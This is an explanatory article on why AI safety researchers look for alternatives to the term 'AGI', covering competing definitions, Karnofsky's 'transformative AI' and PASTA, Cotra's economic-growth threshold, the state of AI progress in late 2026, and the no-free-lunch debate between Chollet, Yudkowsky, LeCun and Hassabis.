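# Transformative AI and other alternatives to "AGI" among AI safety researchers

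## What "AGI" means and why safety researchers looked for other words

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on which tasks count, how many, and whether a system must already do them or only be able to learn them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the leading AI companies, both say they aim to build AGI. AGI is also the usual name for the kind of AI that worries people who work on AI safety. Their central fear is misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

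Many AI safety researchers think "AGI" is a bad name. They still believe that someone could build roughly what the term describes, and that the result could be very dangerous, but they have looked for better words. The best-known substitute is "transformative AI", which Holden Karnofsky defined in 2016 by the size of its effect on the world. Karnofsky was then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has funded much of the research on AI risk and was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has warned for about two decades that machines smarter than people could wipe out humanity. METR, which Transformer's *Going in blind* describes as an AI evaluation nonprofit, tests what new models can do, particularly whether they have abilities that could be dangerous.

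### Origin of the term

The physicist Mark Gubrud was the first to use the phrase, in a 1997 article about military technology. Gubrud had in mind systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could stand in for a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation, as Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues recount in *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023). Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, arrived at the same words independently in 2002, according to TIME, and popularised them with Ben Goertzel, a former boss. (Morris and colleagues, of whom Legg is one, put this a year earlier.)

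The term "AGI" was meant to contrast with the "narrow" AI of the time, when each system did one thing, such as reading zip codes or filtering spam. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that some researchers felt projects like Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, had drawn the field away from its original aim of building broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI then, remembers the term as "a pejorative" that separated colleagues doing serious work from those supposedly wasting their time on games. Bryson adds that some of the games later helped the whole field advance.

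The definition of AGI also narrowed over the years. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. Under the later "coffee test", often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, AGI arrives when a machine can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. But robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs while computers did mathematics easily, and Mitchell says that common definitions then stopped including physical tasks. AGI came to mean roughly whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

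### Four current definitions

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, collected several definitions of AGI in the notes to a 2026 essay arguing against the term. Four of them show how much the definitions vary.

| Whose | Definition | How much | Physical work | Doing or learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Most | Open | Doing |
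| Google DeepMind | AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" | Most | No | Doing |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | A system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can" exhibit | All | No | Doing |
| François Chollet, AI researcher | A system that can "efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data" | No list of tasks | Open | Learning |

Google DeepMind's definition requires a system to do "most" of the cognitive tasks people do, while Hassabis, who runs the company, requires "all" of them. A system that could do nine in ten would therefore be AGI by the first definition but not the second. OpenAI's charter refers to economically valuable work, which includes plumbing and nursing. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI means to include such work, because it shut its robotics division in 2021. If they are right, the charter's wording covers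 a large part of the economy that OpenAI did not intend it to cover.

Chollet drops the list of tasks. By his definition, a model that knew every exam syllabus but could not learn an unfamiliar card game would fail, however much paid work it did. Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, partly agree, since they treat the ability to learn new tasks as a precondition of generality. They also distinguish what a system could do from what people use it for. They would still call a model AGI if it could do most paid work but did little of it because of laws or customs.

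Morris and colleagues propose ranking AGI by level of performance. An "Emerging" AGI does about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, over a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most of them, an "Expert" one the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. Above that is superintelligence, which outperforms everybody. The levels are most useful for comparing other people's definitions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the day were already AGI, used a definition that matches "Emerging". Legg's old definition matches "Competent", and OpenAI's matches "Exceptional". So two people who seem to disagree about whether AI has reached AGI may be using definitions two levels apart. The levels don't settle the disagreement, because Morris and colleagues do not specify which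 tasks to test or how many of them make a system general, as Scientific American points out.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that no technical scheme could settle the dispute over what AGI means. It treats intelligence as what philosophers call a thick concept, like health, because calling behaviour intelligent both describes it and expresses approval. On this view, measuring AGI by economic value ranks paid work above other work, and leaving out physical tasks ranks mental work above manual work. The paper calls Morris and colleagues' decision to leave out physical tasks "unexplained". That is a little harsh, since they discuss the question and note that robotics lags behind, though the lag is a weak reason for the exclusion.

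### Toner's fuzzy cloud

People have long disagreed about how to define AGI, but Toner argues that this disagreement used to be harmless and no longer is. If AI had progressed smoothly, from mouse to chimpanzee to human or from preschooler to PhD, it would have met every definition at about the same time, and nobody would have needed to choose between them. Real systems turned out to have jagged capabilities. They are superhuman at some tasks and weak at others that people find easier, so they can meet one definition years before another.

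Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related points that people imagine as a single point. Many useful concepts are fuzzy (love and justice are among her examples), and the fuzziness mattered little when AI was still far from the cloud. When the alternative was a spam filter, it was clear roughly what kind of system people meant by "AGI". Today's best systems are inside the cloud. They meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so listeners now understand the term in different ways. One might think of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, equipped with tools, another of AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third of a machine that works exactly like a human brain, including consciousness. Toner dates the problem to the 2022 release of ChatGPT, a system that was below human level in most ways but clearly general compared with earlier ones.

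Since 2025, people have disagreed about whether AI has reached AGI, even though many expect to recognize it when they see it. In October of that year, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, proposed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as the standard. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, used that framework to show that AI was already halfway there, and contrasted this with the view of Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that AGI was around a decade away. In January 2026, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said that "by some definitions" AI had already surpassed AGI, as reported in Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026). Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, a post from February, announced that AGI had arrived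 but qualified it as "jagged/operational"; Duraisamy, an engineer, had until then called AGI a distraction. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, looked at similar systems and answered no, because they were still worse than almost all humans at some cognitive tasks.

Toner thinks the right replacement for "AGI" depends on what people wanted the word for. Often they want to predict a phase change, in which life goes on much as now until AGI comes and everything is different. She advises them to name the milestone that would set off the change and say why. One candidate is fully automated AI research and development, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, with AI building better AI at a growing pace. Another is AI as adaptable as humans, which could permanently destroy jobs on a huge scale. She also lists self-sufficient AI, which could operate without people, and AI that is conscious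 or otherwise has moral status, which should change how people treat it.

At other times, speakers only mean that AI still has a lot of room to improve. Toner suggests they say "AI that's far more capable than what we have today" or "superintelligence", meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. She grants that superintelligence is another fuzzy cloud, but a more distant one. She recommends that people who expect AI to transform the world name a more vivid outcome, such as all humans being dead or civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. She prefers energy to economic statistics because, as she understands it, some of the people who have thought most about the question believe huge transformations might not show up in economic figures.

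These replacements vary in quality. A company could roughly tell whether its AI research still needs people. "As adaptable as humans" brings back the comparison that made "AGI" vague, and nobody has an agreed test for consciousness in a machine. By Toner's own reasoning, "superintelligence" is useful only while AI stays far from it. One commenter on the essay thought misleading definitions of superintelligence were already starting to circulate, as they had for AGI. The commenter also suspected that some people find it useful to say AI has already met a very hard standard and adjust the standard to suit, a motive the cloud metaphor leaves out.

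### Two cases

According to *AI 147 Flash Forward*, the AI policy writer Dean Ball was struck by a leap in coding agents in late 2025, especially Anthropic's new model Claude Opus 4.5. He later claimed that Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR and previously at Open Philanthropy, disagreed in the January 2026 issue of her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She wrote that the model could not do some useful cognitive things that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She thought AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, which would explain why they beat human experts at one-shot tasks but did worse at long, open-ended projects.

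The example was arguable. Anthropic's own experiment with an AI-run vending business lost about $2,000 at first but was in profit by the end of 2025, though Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded the AI in another run to give away inventory. A bigger problem is that OpenAI's definition does not specify whether to count work by the task or by the job. A model with the profile Cotra describes could do well by task and badly by job, so two people could agree on every fact about Opus 4.5 and still disagree about whether it was AGI. Cotra seems to take a similar view. She would dispute the claim that AGI is here but finds it "not the most interesting fight", and she tries to avoid the term.

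At Google DeepMind, this gap exists between two of the founders. Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, up to creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Under Legg's proposed test for minimal AGI, a system must pass a broad suite of typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its workings must search for a weak point for months and fail to find one. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg gave even odds of minimal AGI by that year.

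Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. That is close to Legg's forecast for minimal AGI, but Hassabis means something much closer to full AGI. He has proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so in the early 2030s at the soonest. On those figures Hassabis is a good deal more bullish than Legg, which is easy to miss because both use the term "AGI".

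### AGI as a goal

Toner and Cotra consider AGI a poor target for forecasting, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is a poor goal for research. The paper describes six "traps" that already affect AI research and that talk of AGI makes worse. One is that a shared word gives the impression that researchers agree on their goal. Another is that vague goals lead to bad science, because nobody can refute a claim about a concept without clear boundaries and exploratory findings are easily presented as confirming a theory. A third is that researchers present political and ethical choices as technical ones.

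The sharpest criticism in "Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" is that a field can take up a goal because of luck or money, without a good scientific or social case for it. The paper cites OpenAI's focus on economically valuable work as an example. It also criticizes "generality debt", which grows when the makers of a tool that is supposed to be good for everything put off deciding what it is for. The paper recommends pursuing many specific goals and giving more disciplines and communities a say in choosing them.

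This argument only partly applies to safety researchers' use of "AGI". Companies can achieve a badly chosen goal, so the argument gives no reason to think that AGI is impossible or safe. It does weaken the hope that a more precise definition would solve every problem with the term. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are wary even of ARC, the benchmark that grew out of Chollet's definition, because a published test gives researchers one more score to chase. They suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings" as a unifying goal if the field needs one, but this is hardly more specific than AGI.

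### Three ways to define advanced AI

Most definitions of AGI, including those from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Hassabis and Legg, compare the machine with people. The comparison is easy to understand, but someone has to choose which people and tasks to use. When a system is much better at some tasks than others, that choice can determine whether it counts as AGI. A few critics, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, reject this approach because they say even humans don't have general intelligence.

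Another approach is to name a specific ability that would be dangerous, such as carrying out AI research with no human help, and ignore the system's other abilities. This makes the argument narrower, but it relies on measuring that ability. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer that people are still experimenting with ways to detect when a model crosses such a threshold, and that detection may come too late.

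Researchers can also define advanced AI by its effect on the world, regardless of which abilities produce that effect, as Karnofsky did in 2016.

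## Transformative AI: a definition by effect

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) introduced "transformative AI" as Open Philanthropy was about to make the risks of AI a major priority. A grantmaker compares causes by asking how many people a development would affect, and how deeply. Open Philanthropy also believed in "hits-based giving", or backing long shots that would matter enormously if they succeeded. In US policy, the biggest wins it had discussed were worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For AI, Karnofsky started from the largest changes in history, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and asked whether AI could match them. He set aside whether a machine would have humanlike consciousness or emotions, because the answer makes no difference to that question.

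His rough definition is AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This is not an operational definition, meaning one that names a test by which one could tell whether the thing exists. Karnofsky therefore added a more detailed version, in which AI is transformative if it meets any one of three conditions:

1. Science: AI systems could do everything human scientists do, with no human help, to develop some other technology, and that technology eventually gets wide credit as the main driver of such a transition.
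2. Jobs: AI systems could do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
3. AI-centred technology: surveillance, autonomous weapons or something else built around AI becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Unlike the others, the jobs condition sets no requirement about effects. Karnofsky thought that AI with such abilities would probably be enough to transform the economy. His definition by effect therefore contains a definition by ability, which is quite close to the one in OpenAI's charter. He admitted that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other and that even the detailed one leaves plenty of room for judgement.

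Karnofsky wanted the term to be looser than similar terms. He compared it with superintelligence, with AGI (which Wikipedia then defined as a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can) and with high-level machine intelligence, a term from expert surveys for AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Any of these would probably meet the jobs condition. But AI could also transform the world by being better than people in only a few areas. His example is a system that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments to test them, speeding up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. Such a system might be unable to work as a lawyer or a nurse. Its risks and benefits might differ from those of a superintelligence, and Karnofsky didn't want a funder to overlook them because the system wasn't general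 enough.

### The 2036 forecast

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036) at 10% or more. He called this estimate moderately robust, and he was highly confident that the chance was at least 1%. He reasoned partly that AI could have a transformative effect in many ways, some of which would not require copying most of what a human brain does. Because the definition is this loose, someone who thought AGI very unlikely by 2036 could still accept 10% for transformative AI.

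There was little public evidence. In a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, the median researcher gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2024, but Karnofsky suspected that most respondents had answered without much thought. He relied much more on long private discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. All three were close friends of his and early in their careers (Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic). With three other young researchers, they drafted a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not. The list did not seem especially long, and the group's combined views suggested a chance of 10% or more.

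Karnofsky acknowledged that his advisers were not a representative sample, and that he couldn't expect to convince outsiders with conversations nobody had written down. Readers therefore have very little means of checking his estimate. Still, the advisers' sense that deep learning could improve a great deal further has held up well. Karnofsky also quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared working to stop AI "turning evil" with working on overpopulation on Mars, a comparison that looks much worse now than it did then. In 2021 Karnofsky gave a fuller forecast, putting the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

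### Attempts to sharpen the definition

Most people who read the 2016 definition imagined too small a change. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) partly blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to something much more modest. To show the intended scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than the effect of any other event on the chart, including the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, both world wars, and the second and third industrial revolutions, which brought electricity and computers. So AI that mattered as much as electricity would fall well short of Open Philanthropy's standard.

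Other researchers also wanted a term for AI as consequential as electricity. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) found scholars using "transformative AI" in several senses, one of which was anything between a narrow program and superintelligence. They proposed three levels, all involving "practically irreversible change", meaning change that no motivated group could undo.

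| Level | Reach of the change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Broad, and extreme enough to bend the measures of human progress | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

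The levels distinguish how broad a change is from how extreme it is, which the 2016 definition does not. They also create a new confusion, because what Karnofsky calls transformative is "radically transformative" on this scale, while plain "transformative" describes something he would not count. Two people can therefore use "transformative AI" for different levels of change, much as they can use "AGI" for different things.

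Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, needed a definition of transformative AI that she could use in a quantitative model. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) defined it as software with at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution, and expressed that impact as a growth rate. The world economy grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. By analogy, transformative AI is software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it everywhere it was profitable. The economy now grows by 2–3% a year, so the threshold is 20–30% a year.

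If output grows 3% a year, it doubles in about 23 years and is about a third larger after a decade. At 30% growth, it doubles in under three years and is nearly 14 times as large after a decade.

The growth version avoids one objection to the original. A critic of Karnofsky's definition argued that computers might already qualify, since the world economy grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, far more than it did between 1760 and 1840. But thirtyfold growth over 80 years is a little over 4% a year, about four times the rate Cotra gives for the years after 1850. That falls short of a tenfold acceleration, even if all the growth is attributed to software.

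The same critic made a better point about slow change. If growth fell to 1% a year and stayed there for 150 years, AI could still end up running most institutions and locking in the values they follow, but it would never meet the growth test. Cotra's report allows that AI could be transformative without making output follow the formula. This is sensible, but it means the formula can only illustrate the definition, not replace it.

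In 2021 Karnofsky proposed a term that named the mechanism rather than the effect. PASTA, or "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", is one or more AI systems that together do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He hoped to avoid some of the baggage of "AGI", and thought something narrower would be enough to make this the most important century in history. At present, the supply of new ideas depends on the number of people, which grows slowly. PASTA systems could work on making more and better PASTA systems, which would have more ideas, including ideas for making still more.

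PASTA's definition does not specify how large the speed-up must be. The critic quoted above thought scientists might automate their work gradually, from 90% of it to 99% over some years, at a familiar rate of growth. Karnofsky replied that enough automation would make science advance faster than it ever has, though he accepted that this was neither obvious nor proven.

Simple arithmetic illustrates their disagreement. Suppose AI does its share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. If people still do a tenth of the work, science can go at most ten times faster, and if they do a hundredth, at most a hundred times faster. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, so a modest speed-up from partial automation is weak evidence about what full automation would do. But this calculation includes only human labour. If laboratory experiments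 or clinical trials take as long as before, they would still limit the speed of science even if every scientist were automated.

### The three conditions in late 2026

AI comes closest to the science condition in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were solved in about six months, more than were solved between 1992 and 2025. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal models. In October, OpenAI had released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the papers fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%, and each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average.

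Proving theorems is still some way from bringing about a new industrial revolution. One of the October papers proved that a large region contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a result about how the prime numbers are spaced. Leech and colleagues call its significance unprecedented and its practical use "none". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson likewise knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results. But Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects some to follow once people understand the new ideas, and says that anyone who dwells on the lack of direct applications misunderstands how mathematics advances the rest of science.

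The science condition covers everything scientists do, however, and AI's record in AI research is more uneven. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Their success varied widely by type of task. The agents failed three-quarters of the tasks that involved complex code for running models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). OpenAI had said in an earlier *Research acceleration* post (2026) that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

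So AI partly meets the ability half of the science condition. It can do some of what scientists do, sometimes better than any scientist, but it can't yet do all of it alone. It clearly doesn't meet the other half, since no technology developed by AI has driven a transition of any size.

AI doesn't meet the jobs condition either. Many of the world's jobs in 2016 were in farming, building, cleaning and caring for people, which software alone cannot do. AI is closer to meeting the alternative test, half of total wages, because office work pays better. But agents that fail more than half of multi-hour tasks at the company that built them are not ready to take over most office work unaided.

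Economic figures point the same way, though they measure what AI has done, whereas the jobs condition is about what it could do. Federal Reserve staff found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on jobs and productivity still looked small (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). Their paper is based mostly on work they finished in June. The Harvard economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate how much the boom in data centres had added to US output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), he puts the gain at about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the stock market boom that came with it. Those figures include extra spending but not any direct gains in productivity. Furman calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large".

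The gap is vast under the growth version of the definition. Feng (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?") that Furman, in an interview with the Chinese outlet Yicai, predicted US labour productivity growth would rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year and dismissed the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for. Even 10% would be only half of Cotra's lower figure.

The condition about AI-centred technology is harder to measure, because a change in who holds power may not show up in output. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of the surveillance tools and autonomous weapons of their day could irreversibly change policing or war, which would reach their narrow level. Karnofsky's condition requires a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Neither surveillance nor weapons have yet caused one, so this condition is also unmet.

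### Objections to a definition by outcome

People can confirm an effect only after it has happened, and sometimes not even then. The science condition depends on what eventually gets the credit, and historians still disagree about how much credit the steam engine deserves for the industrial revolution. Assigning credit to AI could be even harder, because AI is more a family of inventions than a single one. One response is to define the term by potential, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone explicitly do. Muehlhauser says that Open Philanthropy's forecast is about when such an impact becomes more or less locked in, which could be well before anyone feels it.

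This reply works, but it requires someone to judge in advance, from a system's abilities, what it could bring about. That brings back much of the difficulty that a definition by effect was supposed to avoid. Karnofsky conceded in 2021 that the term was too vague to give to professional forecasters, but maintained that it referred to something important and that he hadn't seen a better way to describe it. I think that defence is adequate for a funder choosing between causes. It is much less adequate for a forecast with a specific year, since two people could live through 2036 and disagree about whether Karnofsky had been right.

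Effects also depend on adoption. If one country banned a model and another used it everywhere, the same software would be transformative only in the second. Furman told Yicai that perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to get large productivity gains from AI, that most have not really put it to use, and that people use only a small part of what existing models can do. The modest economic figures for 2026 therefore understate what the models could do.

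Cotra's proviso about profitable use addresses this objection by assuming that adoption is no obstacle. But economists can only measure actual growth. They have to estimate how fast the economy would grow if every firm used AI wherever it was profitable, and people who disagree about AI's abilities will disagree about that estimate too.

The timing problem is worse in legislation. If a law banned AI that causes a change as large as the industrial revolution, prosecutors could prove a violation only after the change had happened, when a penalty would be no use. Developers couldn't tell beforehand whether they were about to break the law, and regulators would have no grounds to stop them. Drink-driving laws avoid this problem by limiting blood alcohol, so police don't have to wait for a crash. An AI law would need a similar limit, such as a cap on the computing power used in training or a test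 of whether a model can carry out AI research alone. Karnofsky never proposed his definition as statutory language, and a legislature could still use it to explain what a limit is for. To choose the limit, however, legislators would have to decide which abilities are likely to lead to such a change.

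## Whether general intelligence is a coherent idea

To predict which AI systems could transform the world, people have to consider what those systems can do, and the ability AI safety researchers have discussed most is general intelligence. Some critics say general intelligence doesn't exist. If they are right, neither "AGI" nor the warnings about it refer to anything, which is a worse problem than vagueness.

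### Working without a definition

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI before moving to Open Philanthropy, often heard that AGI was too ill-defined to discuss. Pat Hayes, a past president of the AI research society AAAI, declined to predict when human-level AI would arrive because he did not consider the idea meaningful.

Muehlhauser replied in two posts in 2013. In MIRI's *What is Intelligence?*, he argued that exact definitions usually come late in research. People used numbers for millennia before set theory properly defined them in the twentieth century. His closer example was "self-driving car", a term engineers have used loosely since the 1930s. Its vagueness did little to slow them down. The term might or might not cover a car that follows a buried cable, or the Navlab car that drove itself for 98.2% of a trip across the United States in 1995.

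Engineers working on self-driving cars could measure their progress by things such as accident rates and how often a car got stuck. Muehlhauser thought AI researchers were in much the same position, but a better exam score may or may not be a step towards AGI, whereas halving the accident rate is plainly a step towards a car that drives itself.

MIRI's working definition of intelligence was "efficient cross-domain optimization", where optimisation means steering the world towards what an agent prefers. An agent is more intelligent if it can do this in more kinds of environment or with fewer resources. The definition leaves out consciousness and inner workings, so it can apply to an insect, a person or a machine.

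In the companion post, MIRI's *What is AGI?*, Muehlhauser imagined a company bundling the best narrow programs of the day into one product. This "Kludge AI" would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. He pointed out that individual people have a similar profile. But the Kludge AI could not reliably solve problems that nobody had written a program for, or apply what it had learned in one domain to another.

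Muehlhauser then listed four possible tests for AGI, seemingly in order of increasing difficulty. A machine might fool half the judges in a half-hour conversation, pass the coffee test, or enrol at a university and earn a degree. The hardest was the employment test of Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founders, which requires AI programs to be able to fully automate economically important jobs. Muehlhauser suggested an exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial licence. He leaned towards this test, though he doubted any one person could pass a long list of such exams.

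The employment test doesn't quite capture general intelligence in Muehlhauser's sense, because an enormous Kludge AI could pass it with a separate program for every job on the list. Its lack of general intelligence would become apparent only when a new kind of job came along.

Muehlhauser did not put too much trust in any of the tests, and he expected to pick a new definition of AGI within 20 years. In 1958, Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Chess machines later beat the best players but could do nothing else. Muehlhauser suspected that in the 1960s he would have made the same mistake about self-driving cars, because he wouldn't have guessed that Google would map almost every road in advance.

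These arguments are a good answer to people who think the subject is off-limits because the term is vague. They are a weaker reason to keep using the term now that AI has reached the fuzzy cloud Toner describes.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

François Chollet, who defines AGI by learning, once denied that general intelligence was possible. In a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, he appealed to the no-free-lunch theorem, the result that no learning or search method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem, such as being an octopus or being human.

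Coin flips show why the theorem is true. There are eight possible sequences of three flips. For any first two flips, the third is heads in one sequence and tails in another, so no rule for guessing the third flip from the first two can do better than chance across all eight sequences. The same is true of longer sequences. Even after a thousand heads in a row, one possible sequence has heads next and another has tails.

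Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, accepted the theorem but thought it had no bearing on AI. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he argued that the real world does not produce all sequences equally often, so a method should be judged by how well it does in a world with patterns. For example, a coin that has come up heads a million times is much more likely to come up heads again.

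He compared several ways of predicting a coin. One always gives heads a probability of 73%. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, learns from what has happened so far:

probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

Laplace's rule starts with a 50% probability of heads. After four heads and no tails, it gives 5/6. For a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, it gets close to 73% within a couple of hundred flips.

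To compare the two, suppose a predictor gets a penalty of −log₂(*p*) bits on every flip, where *p* is the probability it gave to the side that came up. The penalty for a 50–50 guess is always 1 bit. The fixed predictor's penalty is 0.45 bits for heads and 1.89 for tails. On a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, its average penalty is 0.73 × 0.45 + 0.27 × 1.89, or about 0.84 bits a flip. On a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, the average is 0.07 × 0.45 + 0.93 × 1.89, or about 1.79.

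| Average penalty per flip, in bits | 73% coin | 7% coin | Fair coin | Repeating heads-tails-tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50–50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always say 73% heads | 0.84 | 1.79 | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Laplace's rule, in the long run | 0.84 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.92 |

The fixed predictor does as well as possible on the coin it was made for, but worse than guessing on the others. Laplace's rule approaches the best possible score on all three coins. Over the first thousand flips, it loses only about four or five bits in total by having to learn, a small loss even on the fair coin, where there is nothing to learn.

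Laplace's rule does poorly in the last column because it only counts heads and tails. A person would soon spot the repeating pattern and predict almost every flip, so Yudkowsky ranks people as more general than Laplace's rule. He ranks Solomonoff induction above people. It is a theoretical method that considers every program that could have produced the data and favours the shortest. It could learn any pattern that a short enough program can generate.

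But no real computer can run Solomonoff induction, the most general method in Yudkowsky's ranking. The coin example gives "more general" a clear meaning in a world with patterns, but it provides no evidence that a very general machine is feasible, let alone cheap.

Yudkowsky argued that anyone who claims general intelligence is impossible has to explain why the same argument doesn't rule out humans doing so much more than chimpanzees. The no-free-lunch theorem, for example, applies to brains as much as to computers, yet people have walked on the Moon.

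Chollet doubted that a human brain would survive for long in an octopus's body, because the brain has built-in expectations about hands and eyes. Yudkowsky replied that a head start is different from an inability to learn. Suppose one predictor always gives a coin a 73% chance of heads, and another uses Laplace's rule to update its estimate after each flip, starting as if 72 heads and 26 tails had already been recorded. Both start at 73%. If the coin actually lands heads 7% of the time, the second predictor's estimate will be down to about 13% after a thousand flips and still falling, while the first will stay at 73%. People have learned to drive cars and fly planes, which suggests that learning can overcome much of their specialisation.

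Yudkowsky's other example is less convincing. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. He took this as a sign that a machine might not need anything like a human upbringing to become good at reasoning or science. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can practise by playing against itself as often as needed, which isn't possible in medicine or politics.

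### Whether people are general

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, revived the argument on a podcast in December 2025. He called general intelligence "complete BS", arguing that human intelligence is highly specialised and people only imagine it is general. His example was chess, where machines easily beat people because people don't have enough memory to search through many possible moves.

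Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a system is general if it could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and today's large AI models come close to that. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

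LeCun and three co-authors responded in February with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that unlimited time and memory are irrelevant because real people have little of either and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots.

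This is a fair reply to the part about theory. An old home computer could also compute anything, given enough time and memory, and nobody would call it intelligent. But "all possible problems" is a strange standard for judging people. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ rules, more than 10³⁰⁸, that turn ten yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer, and almost none of them has any pattern. Someone who had seen 1,000 of a patternless rule's 1,024 answers would know nothing about the other 24, and the same is true of every possible learner, human or not. This is the no-free-lunch theorem again, and Yudkowsky's answer, that the problems people care about mostly do have patterns, still works.

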